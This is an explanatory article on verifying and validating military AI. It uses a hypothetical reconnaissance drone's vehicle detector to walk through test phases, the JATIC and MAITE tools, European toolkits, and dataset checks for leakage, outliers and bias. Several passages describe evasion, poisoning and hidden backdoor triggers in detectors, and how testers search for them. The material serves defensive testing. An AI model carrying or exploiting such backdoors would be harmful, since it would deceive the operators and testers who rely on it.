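# Tools for verifying and validating military AI: model probes and adversarial testbeds

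## What does it mean to verify and validate a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in imagery, steer uncrewed vehicles, sort intelligence and draft text. Verification and validation (V&V) take place before a force fields such a system. Verification shows that the system meets its specification, and validation shows that it does what its users need in the real conditions of use. *Product Verification*, part of NASA's engineering guidance, sums up verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers and technicians run verification tests against an approved list of requirements, in a controlled setting where they can trace a failure to its cause. Validation tests have typical users work with the product in realistic or simulated conditions, to find out whether they can carry out their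 mission.

A hypothetical but ordinary reconnaissance drone shows how much verification and validation can differ. The small drone carries a camera and a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle it detects in the video. A radio link sends the boxes to an operator on the ground, who decides how to respond. The specification requires the drone to find at least 90% of vehicles, with no more than one false alarm a minute, in daylight and dry weather, from 100 to 400 metres above farmland and small towns. These operating conditions make up the drone's operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the stated range of weather, terrain, sensor type and other conditions in which a system should work.

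Testers can verify the drone by flying it over trucks within those limits and counting how many it detects. The drone passes this test, but it fails validation when a reconnaissance platoon takes it on exercise. The boxes flicker so much that operators stop looking at them, and the vehicles the platoon cares about are under nets at the edge of a wood, a case the specification doesn't cover.

### Who tests what

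In test and evaluation (T&E), the military tests a system and judges from the results whether it is fit for use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes two traditional phases. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets technical specifications and contract requirements. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. Developmental testing corresponds loosely to verification, and operational testing to validation.

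The contractor builds the drone's model and tests it first. A government program manager buys the system and has to use the contract to secure the data and access the testers will need. Government developmental testers then check the system against its specification, and an operational test agency runs the mission tests. Users explain how they plan to use the drone, and people like its future operators fly it in the operational tests.

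The parties also divide the data. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the developer trains the model on a training dataset, tunes it on a validation dataset, and shares a third set, the test dataset, with the government. An independent test dataset, which has no item in common with the other three, stays out of the developer's hands, for the same reason that teachers do not hand out the exam in advance. (The "validation dataset" is a trap for newcomers. It serves for tuning, and good results on it validate nothing in the V&V sense.)

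Five public bodies recur in this field:

- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which issues guidance and shared tools for testing AI, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported, with its programs unchanged.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, belongs, like that office, to a group of innovation organisations that the department's chief technology officer leads, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*.
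- The Pentagon's operational test office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational tests of major systems and evaluates whether the autonomous weapons under its oversight have met the standards for V&V.
- The European Defence Agency helps the European Union's member states to run joint defence research and to develop equipment together.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, publishes vocabulary and measurement methods for AI.

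### Why ordinary software testing falls short

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A tester can read them, work out the correct output for each kind of input, and try the boundary cases. This works well enough for older AI that follows hand-written rules, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such AI as "just software". A tester cannot check the drone's detector this way, because an optimisation procedure set its parameters, perhaps hundreds of millions of them, by correcting its errors on labelled images. No line of code defines what a truck looks like, and individual parameters have no meaning that a tester could check.

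So the tester lacks what software engineers call a test oracle, a specification of the correct output for any given input. Nobody can write down a rule that gives the right boxes for every possible image, and people can label only a finite set of images by hand. Testers can sometimes get around the missing answers with metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs. For example, if they mirror an image, the boxes should mirror too. This catches inconsistent outputs, but not a detector that misses the same truck in both versions.

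Nor can anyone try all the inputs. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels consists of 1,228,800 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the count of possible images has almost three million digits. Most of them are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. Testers therefore sample. Suppose that the drone finds 9,300 of 10,000 vehicles in a test. If those 10,000 are independent draws from the conditions of actual use, statistics gives a 95% margin of error of

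1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. That sounds excellent, and all of it hangs on the "if". Successive frames of one video are nowhere near independent, and the conditions of use rarely stay those of the test.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), it often happens gradually, as the landscape changes or dirt builds up on a sensor, but even an update to a sensor's software can cause it. Models also cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside their training data. The drone's network, trained on summer footage, will still draw boxes on snowy footage, and its output may not show the operator that the boxes have become less accurate.

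Even within the design domain, average performance can hide failures. For an aircraft, engineers can state the limits of acceptable performance as ranges of altitude and speed. Performance mostly changes smoothly within those ranges, and engineers can predict the exceptions from physics, such as the jolt near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, learned models have no equivalent theory. Small changes in input can cause sudden, large changes in output, and failures may be scattered throughout the range of conditions rather than concentrated at its edges. Classical test plans measure performance at selected points and interpolate between them, so they tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. The guidebook therefore calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. Testers can estimate the average by sampling, but they have to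 search for the worst case, using automated searches or a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses before a real one does.

Retraining then invalidates some of the earlier test results. When a programmer repairs a conventional program, testers can often tell which functions the repair affects. But when the contractor adds 2,000 snowy images to fix the drone's poor detection in winter, the optimisation may shift parameters throughout the network. Detection over desert may change as well, and nobody can generally predict by how much. Even training again on the same dataset can produce a different model. The old sequence of developmental test, operational test and fielding assumed that the product would not change, and the National Academies conclude that processes built on that assumption fail for AI. The practical answer is to repeat the tests after every change, which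 is feasible only with a toolchain, a set of connected software tools that covers every step from data checks to the final report.

### What defence adds

Civilian developers face these problems too, but a maker of self-driving cars can collect new footage from its own fleet every day. Military data are scarce, secrecy limits who may handle much of what exists, and forward units may lack the bandwidth to send new recordings home. The events that matter most can also be the rarest. A dataset that represents everyday conditions may therefore be the wrong one for judging a military system, as the Department of Defense points out. If one vehicle in 5,000 is an enemy air-defence launcher, a representative sample of 10,000 vehicles contains about two launchers. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic images, but someone then has to validate those images.

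Then there is the enemy, who studies the system and adapts. NIST (2025) sorts the attacks by the stage at which they occur:

- **Evasion** changes a model's input at the time of use so that the output is wrong. The enemy might lay a printed pattern over a truck's roof that makes the drone's network miss it. Researchers have done something similar to road signs with black and white stickers.
- **Poisoning** tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A compromised supplier of labelled images could mark trucks of one type as farm buildings.
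- A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The drone might find every vehicle except those with an orange panel on the bonnet.

Backdoors are hard to test for because a model that contains one can score perfectly on every image without the trigger. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. Evasion has a natural measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs on which a model stays correct under every attack allowed by a stated threat model (an explicit list of what the attacker can do). The figure is only as good as that list. NIST describes published defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. It also recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the real attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than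 using optimised perturbations. A military threat model should likewise include simple physical camouflage, such as mud and branches.

Testers can mount stronger attacks when they have more access to the system. Black-box testers see only inputs and outputs. White-box testers also see the weights (the learned parameters) and the network's internal values, so they can calculate which change to an image would most increase the network's error. Many arrangements fall between the two. Restricting attackers to black-box access gives limited protection, since recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to NIST. But a tester with only black-box access may miss the worst case.

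Contractors often have commercial reasons to withhold weights and training data. The Department of Defense tells program managers in its manual to make trained models and developers' datasets available to the test team, but acknowledges in its guidebook that the usual data rights may not include them. The tests that a team can run on the drone's network therefore depend partly on a contract signed years earlier.

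Finally, the model is one part among sensors, links and operators. The system under test may be the network alone or the complete drone with its crew, and a result for one does not carry over to the other. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) separates four levels of testing, which look like this for the drone:

| Level | What testers evaluate | A question about the drone |
|---|---|---|
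| AI model | The model and its data | Does the network find trucks in stored images? |
| Systems integration | The model's reliability, compatibility and security inside the system | Does it still find them on the drone's small computer, with the real camera and radio? |
| Human-systems integration | Whether the system helps people to observe, decide and act | Does the operator notice a correct box in time, and doubt a wrong one? |
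| Operational | Representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries | Does the platoon find a column that is hiding from it? |

Contractors often compress a network to fit it onto a small computer, and this alone can change its behaviour between the first level and the second. An enemy can also find easier targets in the wider system than in the network's mathematics. The National Academies judge that ordinary cyber threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often pose a greater risk than the new attacks on AI.

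### Models that detect and models that write or act

The drone's network is what NIST calls predictive AI. It assigns labels or numbers to an input, and a person can usually say whether the label is right. Generative AI produces text, images or code. If a language model turned the drone's detections into a written report for headquarters, many different reports might be acceptable, and a fluent one might describe a convoy that never existed. Users also give these models tasks they weren't designed for, so testers have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably and how well it does each one. An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent that could redirect the drone might make a small mistake early on and then base ten further steps on it.

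Military test procedures were developed mainly for predictive AI. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples, and it leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature. Even so, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its hub for generative models, in December 2025 and plans to add more models to it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

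### Probes and testbeds

A model probe is any tool that examines a trained model, either by sending it chosen inputs or by reading its internal values. The word is confusing because two communities use it differently. For people who test security, a probe is usually an input or a batch of inputs, such as images of the same truck in ten densities of fog, used to find where detection fails. The Department of Defense uses a related word, "interrogation", for querying an AI system to obtain information, and lists it among the hostile techniques that survivability tests must include.

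Researchers who study the insides of networks use "probe" differently, to mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal values. The name "activation probe" distinguishes this meaning. When the drone's network processes a frame, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, h. The simplest activation probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and flags the frame if the total, w·h + b, exceeds a threshold. Its developer chooses w and b from labelled examples, such as frames with and without a known backdoor trigger. Such a probe needs white-box access, whereas the fog test needs only the drone and some images.

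An adversarial testbed is a controlled environment in which testers attack a system and measure the effect. It can be a program that alters stored images, a flight simulator with virtual trucks under nets, or a range where soldiers hide real trucks and jam the radio link. The image program can run a million attacks overnight, but it doesn't test the operator. Tests on the range include the operator, the dust and the failing radio, though budget and weather may limit testers to a few dozen flights.

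## Which tools does a toolchain need, and how do they connect?

A complete toolchain for testing the reconnaissance drone performs ten functions, each meant to catch a failure that the others can easily miss. A fog test and a range with hidden trucks cover only some of these functions.

| Function | Input | Output | Failure it exists to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Images, labels, metadata | Duplicates, outliers, doubtful labels, gaps | Test images are near-copies of training images, so the score is too high |
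| Performance measurement | Model, labelled test data, metric | Scores, overall and by class or condition | The detector misses more than 10% of vehicles |
| Natural perturbation | Test images and a model of haze, blur or noise | Scores at each strength of the disturbance | Detection collapses in light haze |
| Attack | Model, test data, threat model | Altered inputs and robust accuracy | A printed pattern hides a truck |
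| Explanation | Model and one image | A map of the pixels that influenced the output | The detector responds to roads instead of trucks |
| Uncertainty | Confidence scores and correct answers | The gap between confidence and accuracy | Boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time |
| Inspection of internals | Weights and internal values | Signs of a backdoor or other hidden property | An orange panel switches detection off |
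| System simulation | Model, simulated sensors and aircraft, scenarios | Mission outcomes under varied conditions | Correct boxes reach the operator too late |
| Reporting | Results from all the other tools | A record that others can read and reproduce | Nobody knows which version of the model passed |
| Monitoring | Inputs and outputs of the fielded system | Alarms about drift | Accuracy falls in the first winter |

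Testers return to earlier functions as they work. When the detector seems to miss a truck, for example, the label may be wrong, and the tester has to go back to the data. CDAO's February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, list similar lessons from programs that the office had supported. Teams will almost certainly split their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, so they should hold some back. They will also start with the wrong metrics.

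The functions also differ in maturity. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a presentation on behalf of CDAO, Elliott (2022) listed eight kinds of model test, from data perturbation and attacks to the calibration of confidence scores, but did not include system simulation. Elliott separately presented monitoring as a new research effort with basic questions still open, such as how to instrument a fielded system and when to intervene.

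Plenty of tools exist for most of the ten functions, but connecting them is harder because separate teams wrote them for different programming frameworks and data formats. Suppose a test office has five detectors, eight datasets, six ways to alter an image and four metrics, which allow 5 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 960 different tests. If every component follows one shared interface, the office needs at most 5 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 23 wrappers, one for each component, to run any of these tests. Without a shared interface, someone has to write new translation code for each combination. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* describes this code as often fragile and poorly documented.

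### JATIC, the Pentagon's shared tools

The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the largest public military attempt to make AI test tools work together. Before it, different programs built their own tools with little assurance that these would be compatible, according to *CDAO JATIC* by Kitware, a company that makes two of the JATIC tools.

In August 2022, JATIC was mostly a vision, which Elliott described as interoperable software for many kinds of models and tasks, but CDAO could already draw on some existing tools. DARPA research had produced Armory, a platform for attacking models, and XAITK, a toolkit for explaining their outputs. MORSE Corp had built Themis, a test harness that treats each vendor's model as a black box behind a standard interface and lets vendors check their own results. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had built VORTEX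 for testing models on streaming video.

CDAO issued its call to industry on 21 November 2022 and gave vendors until 3 January 2023 to register, Bennet (2022) reported. Vendors were to supply prototypes, and the selected ones would get the chance to develop theirs into finished products. By February 2024 CDAO could list eleven tools from seven makers. Five of the eleven had already existed as open-source software:

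- IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, and Two Six's Armory, which runs such attacks at scale.
- ARiA's library for measuring the similarity, drift and complexity of datasets.
- Kitware's XAITK and its Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which imitates the effects of real sensors and conditions on images.
- MIT's rAI Toolbox, which perturbs data, and a toolbox of common types and protocols, the job that a library called MAITE does now.
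- MORSE Corp's Terminus, which splits datasets without skewing subgroups, RealLabel, which uses a model's predictions to find probable labelling errors, and Gradient, which writes PowerPoint reports straight from Python.
- Quansight's Nebari, a platform on which data science teams can work together.

For test teams without such a platform, CDAO also offered RAVEN, a package of open-source software that schedules tests, tracks model versions and displays results.

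CDAO limited JATIC to the AI model, the lowest of its four levels of testing, and began with image classification and object detection. This is a sensible place to start because a tool that tests a detector can serve many missions, whereas testing a complete system requires knowledge of each mission. CDAO had already identified inexperienced testers, tools that don't scale across missions, and a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as problems. Shared libraries can help with the first two, but a gap remains in the third because altered images reproduce only a small part of operational conditions.

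JATIC was still running in 2026. The Pentagon funds it from fiscal year 2023 to fiscal year 2029, according to OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation*. CDAO's official resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, listed it in March, and CDAO still listed it in July. The program continued after a reorganisation in which, CDAO (2025) announced, the office moved under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief on 14 August 2025. The office's later change of name did not alter the status of its programs, according to ExecutiveGov. The funding dates and web listings do not show how many fielded systems JATIC's tools have helped to test.

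The program has stayed focused on images. In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sought a separate evaluation harness for AI more broadly that could test any contractor's model (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

### How MAITE makes components fit

MAITE, short for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, connects the JATIC tools by specifying how the parts of a test exchange data. Each supplier decides how its own part works internally. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) describes each data item as an input, a target and metadata. For the drone, the input is an image, stored as an array of colour channels, rows and columns. For each box, the target contains the corner coordinates, a class label and a confidence score. The metadata must include an identifier and can include other information,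 such as altitude.

MAITE defines five types of component that handle such items:

| Component | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The position of an item | One image with its correct boxes and its metadata |
| DataLoader | Nothing; the test program loops over it | Batches of images, correct boxes and metadata, one after another |
| Augmentation | A batch | A modified batch, which may include notes on the change |
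| Model | The images in a batch | Predicted boxes, labels and scores for each image |
| Metric | Predictions, correct boxes and metadata, batch by batch | Named scores, on request |

Predictions and correct answers have the same format, so a metric can compare them directly. The model receives neither the correct boxes nor the metadata. This prevents the answers from leaking to the model, but it causes difficulty for some military systems that use metadata. If the drone's detector also used altitude to judge how large a truck should appear, the contractor would have to work around the standard image interface.

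Suppliers can keep their preferred frameworks because MAITE accepts the different array types used by PyTorch, NumPy and JAX under a general type called ArrayLike. Each component converts the arrays it receives to the type it uses internally, unless they already have that type.

Python usually reveals that two pieces of code don't fit only when it runs them, perhaps three hours into a test. MAITE moves the discovery forward with structural types. Under a conventional interface, the contractor would have to declare that its detector belongs to MAITE's family of models. Under a structural type, any object qualifies if it has the right methods and attributes, much as any plug with the right pins fits a socket. The check works as follows:

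1. The person assembling the test writes a line such as `detector: Model = ContractorDetector()`, which labels the detector as a MAITE model.
2. A static type checker, a program that analyses code without running it, looks up what a MAITE model needs: metadata with an identifier, and a function that turns a sequence of images into a sequence of detection results.
3. The checker compares these requirements with the contractor's code. The detector must accept every type of input that MAITE allows, though it may return something more specific than MAITE requires.
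4. If anything differs, the checker reports an error at that line, before anyone has loaded an image.

A detector that accepts only PyTorch arrays fails, because another component might pass it a NumPy array. One that accepts any array and always returns NumPy arrays is fine.

The type check does not, however, cover an array's shape or the meaning of its numbers, because ArrayLike specifies only that a value is some kind of array. MAITE's documentation defines a box by two corners. A detector that returned a centre, a width and a height instead would pass the type check but score close to zero. The same can happen if class 2 is "truck" in the detector's output and "bus" in the dataset. A dataset's metadata can include a dictionary of class names, but only an identifier is required. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore defines a MAITE component as one that has the right structure and follows the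 prescribed meanings. Someone has to check those meanings against the documentation, since software can check only the structure.

### One test with parts from four suppliers

Suppose a government test agency wants to know how well the drone's detector works in haze, which the specification covers as dry weather. The contractor supplies the detector, and the agency supplies 2,000 labelled images that contain 3,000 vehicles. Kitware's toolkit, NRTK, supplies the haze, and its *JATIC Interoperability* provides adapters that turn the toolkit's image changes into MAITE augmentations. A statistics firm supplies a metric for recall, the share of vehicles that the detector finds.

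Once each part has its wrapper, MAITE's `evaluate` function runs the whole test:

```python
scores, predictions, batches = evaluate(
    model=detector,          # contractor
    dataset=test_images,     # test agency
    augmentation=haze,       # Kitware
    metric=recall,           # statistics firm
    batch_size=8,
    return_preds=True,
    return_augmented_data=True,
)
```

The function takes eight items from the dataset and passes them to the haze augmentation. In a simple version of haze, each new pixel is 60% of the old one plus 40% of a uniform light grey. If the grey has a brightness of 200, a dark truck goes from 50 to 110 and the field around it goes from 120 to 152, so the difference between them shrinks from 70 to 42. The trucks haven't moved, so the correct boxes stay the same. The augmentation can record the haze density in the metadata.

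The detector then receives the eight hazy images and returns its boxes, which the metric stores with the correct ones. After 250 batches, the function gets the result from the metric. Suppose the detector found 2,340 of the 3,000 vehicles, a recall of 78%, well short of the required 90%. The agency runs the same line without the augmentation, and the detector finds 2,790, or 93%. The two runs differ only in the haze, so the haze accounts for the loss. To test a rival's detector, the agency would change one argument.

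The last two arguments make the function also return the predictions and the altered images. A careful tester will draw the boxes on a few dozen of those images before trusting either number. This is the quickest way to discover swapped class numbers, or haze so thick that a person couldn't find the trucks.

The metric deserves as much scrutiny as the detector. Testers commonly use intersection over union to decide whether a predicted box matches a real vehicle. This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In an example from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the predicted box runs from 180 to 270 pixels in both directions and the correct one from 200 to 300. They share 70 × 70 = 4,900 pixels and together cover 8,100 + 10,000 − 4,900 = 13,200, which gives 0.37. Many tests require at least 0.5, so this detection would count as a miss in those tests.

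The example, which is meant to demonstrate the interface, averages three such pairs and gets 0.68. It pairs the first predicted box with the first correct one, the second with the second, and so on. It fully satisfies MAITE, but it cannot count a vehicle that the detector missed altogether, which is what the drone's specification is about.

### checkmaite and the comparison of results

Many testers find it hard to write even a short Python program. OpenTeams developed checkmaite for analysts who know their models and data but not the individual JATIC tools. It offers those tools through a graphical interface as well as through code. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* covers four functions of DataEval, JATIC's library for checking datasets, along with NRTK for perturbation and XAITK for explanation. Long tests can run in the background or on other machines. The guide includes no attack library,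 so a tester who wants to attack a model has to set one up separately.

The more original part of checkmaite is its store of results. Each test produces a large, complicated Python object, so comparing fifty tests means loading fifty objects and extracting the relevant number from each. OpenTeams' *The Analytics Store* describes an alternative in which each tool reduces a run to a few rows in a plain table. Analysts can search the table with SQL, the standard database query language, even if they don't use Python. For the haze test, a row would contain the run, dataset and model identifiers, the type and strength of the perturbation, and one score.

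This helps when the contractor delivers a retrained detector. The agency repeats the haze test and uses one query to compare the recall of the old and new versions at every haze density. Another query can combine tables from different tools, for example to check whether the detector does worst on the datasets with the most outliers.

The store never alters or deletes a row. If a tester makes a mistake, the faulty run stays and later queries have to filter it out, which is inconvenient but good for an audit. The rows contain only summaries, so anyone who wants to see which truck the detector missed needs the original output. Queries match datasets by identifier, so if two teams both call their images "winter-test", the store will treat them as the same dataset. OpenTeams points out that the store is not a full experiment tracker, since it doesn't keep images, models or other files from a run.

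### European approaches

European defence companies share no public interface library comparable to MAITE, but they do have product suites and discuss methods with one another. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes an annex of example frameworks and toolkits that a working group submitted in May 2025.

The group sets out a ten-level development process that runs from first principles to monitoring in service, with a review at the end of each level. If any component of the fielded version changes, including through retraining, that version must return to the integration level or earlier. The group also wants tests for drift well before deployment.

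Its lists of tools are shorter and more uneven. Of the four open-source tools, CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox generate attacks, Microsoft's RobustDG helps models cope with unfamiliar data, and TensorFlow Privacy protects sensitive training data. The commercial list names HiddenLayer, Protopia and Bosch. Several of these products protect a model rather than test it. The working group presents both lists as incomplete examples that need updating, so readers can use them to start a search but not to choose one tool over another.

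The annex describes two industrial products at greater length. Both accounts are essentially vendors' descriptions, without measured results.

IABG, a German company that advises on defence projects, uses its safeAI-kit to evaluate a customer's model and then delivers a report. For an object detector, it needs annotated images, information about the test scenarios and black-box access to the model. It examines the dataset and the model's performance, robustness to disturbed inputs, explainability and uncertainty. Most methods use only the model's outputs, though some can give more detail with white-box access.

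The kit supports ONNX, an open file format that lets models move between frameworks. ONNX standardises the model file and so complements MAITE, which standardises the exchange of data around a model. An ONNX file normally contains the weights, so a contractor who hands one over gives the tester more than black-box access. To protect the weights, the contractor would have to keep the model on its own computers and let the tester send images to it.

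**The Ansys suite.** Ansys, a maker of engineering software, starts with the aircraft as a whole. Engineers often draw development as a V, with the left side going down from requirements to detailed design and the right side going back up through tests of larger and larger parts. For AI, Ansys makes the diagram look like a W by adding a second, inner V, in which developers design, train and validate the model. It also adds a parallel process for managing data.

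In rough outline, engineers would first describe the drone's operational design domain with ranges and probabilities, such as how often the drone will fly above 300 metres. A safety assessment would then determine how many errors the whole system can tolerate and how many of those the detector may make. The engineers would test the detector alone for sensitivity and robustness, then test it inside a simulated drone that flies through scenarios with simulated sensors. Finally, they would convert the model into code for the drone's computer in a way that should preserve the model's behaviour.

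Ten Ansys products support these steps. One analyses hazards and possible cyberattacks, others simulate missions, aircraft and sensors, and SCADE generates embedded code that complies with safety standards in aviation and other industries. Of these toolsets, only the Ansys one covers the route from a requirement to the finished aircraft, but it also ties the customer most closely to a single vendor.

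France took a more collective approach through its Confiance.ai program. From 2021 to 2024, Airbus, Naval Group, Safran, Thales and other manufacturers, including carmakers, worked with public research institutes on methods and tools for trustworthy AI in critical systems. The program's successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association, continues this work. Confiance.ai served civilian industry at least as much as defence. A defence ministry would still have to add its own threat models and trials with troops.

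Set against the ten functions, the toolsets of JATIC, IABG and Ansys have quite different gaps:

| Function | JATIC | safeAI-kit | Ansys suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Yes | Yes | Specifies the data needed; no inspection of images described |
| Performance measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes, largely in simulation |
| Natural perturbation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with simulated sensors |
| Attack | Yes | Not described | Analysis of possible attacks only |
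| Explanation | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Uncertainty | No dedicated tool on the 2024 list | Yes | Not described |
| Inspection of internals | No dedicated tool on the 2024 list | Not described | Not described |
| System simulation | Outside its scope | Not described | Yes |
| Reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, for safety work |
| Monitoring | Left to a separate project | Not described | Not described |

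CDAO planned a separate monitoring project, COBRRA, for fiscal year 2025. *Breaking Down the DOD’s Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2026) describes it as lightweight software that would monitor fielded models for drift and unusual inputs.

Together, the three toolsets would fill most of the table, but they would not form one toolchain. In MAITE's `evaluate` function, data flow in one direction, from a fixed set of images through the model to a score. A flight simulator needs a loop. If the detector misses a truck, the operator may turn the drone the wrong way, and the next image will show a different field. No dataset can contain that image in advance, so an engineer who wants to combine the haze test with the simulated flight has to write the code that connects them.

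## How are the training and test data checked?

The haze test's results, 93% recall on clear images and 78% on hazy ones, both depend on the same 2,000 labelled images. If those images are flawed, both figures are wrong, and so is every later score on the same set, including robust accuracy under attack. Adding more images of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong value.

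JATIC's dataset library, DataEval, can find many such flaws before anyone trains or scores a model. One of the worst is leakage, in which a model gets information during development that it won't have when it is used. DataEval's *Data Leakage* cites a survey of 17 scientific fields that found 329 papers whose results did not hold up once the leakage was corrected.

When training and test sets are drawn from the same drone video, information easily leaks between them. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 30 almost identical pictures of a truck every second. If someone shuffles the frames and puts every fifth one into the test set, the two sets share no images, but the network has trained on the same truck from the same angle a thirtieth of a second earlier. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this problem in VisDrone, a widely used collection of aerial images, where a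 model can score well by memorising the background.

Leakage can have a large effect on test results. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) scored one detector on HIT-UAV, a set of infrared drone images. The detector found 32.7% of the people under the published split, but only 12.3% when whole blocks of related frames were kept out of training. This comparison is exploratory, partly because the researchers had chosen one component of the detector using frames from some of the held-out blocks, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. On a second dataset, where they had already kept locations separate, duplicates changed the results by less than one point. For the drone, this means assigning each whole flight or location to a single set before anyone shuffles frames.

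Even a moderate leak of training data into the test set can determine whether a detector meets a contract's requirements. Suppose 30% of the vehicles in the test set are near-copies from training, and the detector finds 99% of those but only 87% of the others. Its score is 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 87% = 90.6%, which passes the 90% requirement, but in a new place it would find only about 87% and fail.

Test scores can also leak information about the test set. If the contractor submits forty versions of the detector and keeps the one that scores best, part of that version's lead is luck on those particular images. No analysis of the images can reveal this, so the agency has to limit the number of evaluations and replace the test images from time to time.

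### Cleaning

DataEval looks for duplicates in three ways. The simplest computes a fingerprint of each image's raw data, and identical images have identical fingerprints. Changing a single pixel defeats this method, so the second one uses a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of what the image roughly looks like:

1. The software shrinks the image to a small grey square.
2. It breaks the square down into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and keeps only the coarsest.
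3. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.
4. It counts the positions at which the strings of two images differ. If there are few, it reports a near-duplicate.

Compressing an image or changing its brightness barely changes its hash. OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* lists crops, rotations and mirror images as weaknesses of the hash. A variant handles mirror images and quarter turns, which helps when a drone flies back over the same truck from the opposite direction, but not when it returns at a 30-degree angle.

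The third method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pre-trained network produces from images. Similar images get similar lists, and DataEval groups images whose lists are close together. This can match two quite different photographs of the same truck, but it can also match different trucks in similar fields, so someone has to check the matches. If a test image has a near-copy in the training data, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) recommends deleting the training copy, or the test copy if that isn't possible.

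Cleaning also covers outliers, images with unusual brightness, sharpness, size or other properties. One of the tests that DataEval's *Data Integrity* describes is the modified z-score,

0.6745 × |x − median| / MAD,

where x is the image's value and MAD is the median distance of all images from the median. If the median brightness is 120 and the MAD is 10, an image with a brightness of 40 scores 5.4 and exceeds the usual threshold of 3.5. The formula uses medians because a few broken frames can inflate an ordinary standard deviation so much that they no longer stand out.

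A dark image flagged as an outlier may come from a faulty camera, or it may show a real truck at dusk. A tester who automatically deletes all outliers will remove some of the hardest valid cases and raise the model's test score. DataEval's *Acting on Results* therefore treats each flag as a reason to investigate.

### Wrong labels

Wrong or missing labels in the test set make a detector's score inaccurate. If an annotator has labeled a truck as a bus, the test penalizes a detector that correctly reports a truck and rewards one that reports a bus. If the annotator overlooked the truck, the test counts a correct detection as a false alarm, and the drone's specification allows only one false alarm a minute.

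DataEval searches for wrong labels by comparing distances between embeddings. For each item, it divides the average distance to the nearest neighbours with the same label by the average distance to the nearest neighbours with other labels. A ratio of 1 or more counts as suspect. For example, if a vehicle labelled "bus" lies at an average distance of 8 from the nearest buses and 5 from the nearest vehicles of other types, its ratio is 1.6. The software ranks the suspects and often proposes a new label, but a person has to decide, since a correctly labelled bus that looks like a truck also gets a high ratio. To help find missing labels, DataEval can list images without any boxes, but it can't identify an image in which the annotator marked only two of three trucks.

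### Bias and shortcuts

Even when images are clean and correctly labelled, a network can learn to rely on a feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer in its data. This is called shortcut learning. Suppose the training set contains 500 images of missile launchers, all in desert, and 500 of trucks, 100 in desert and 400 on farmland. A network that labels every desert image "launcher" and every farmland image "truck" is right 900 times out of 1,000. If the test images come from the same recording campaigns, it scores 90% on those too, but it would mislabel a launcher on farmland as a truck.

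To detect such links, DataEval compares the labels with the metadata, such as background, sensor or time of day. The measure in DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* is normalised mutual information. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; M) = Σ p(y, m) log₂ [p(y, m) / (p(y) p(m))],

where Y is the label and M the background. With equal numbers of launchers and trucks, the uncertainty about the label, or its entropy, is 1 bit. Knowing the background reduces it to 0.39 bits, so the mutual information is 0.61. DataEval divides this by the smaller of the two variables' entropies, here 0.97 for the background, and gets 0.63 on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1. OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial* advises users to investigate values near or above 0.5.

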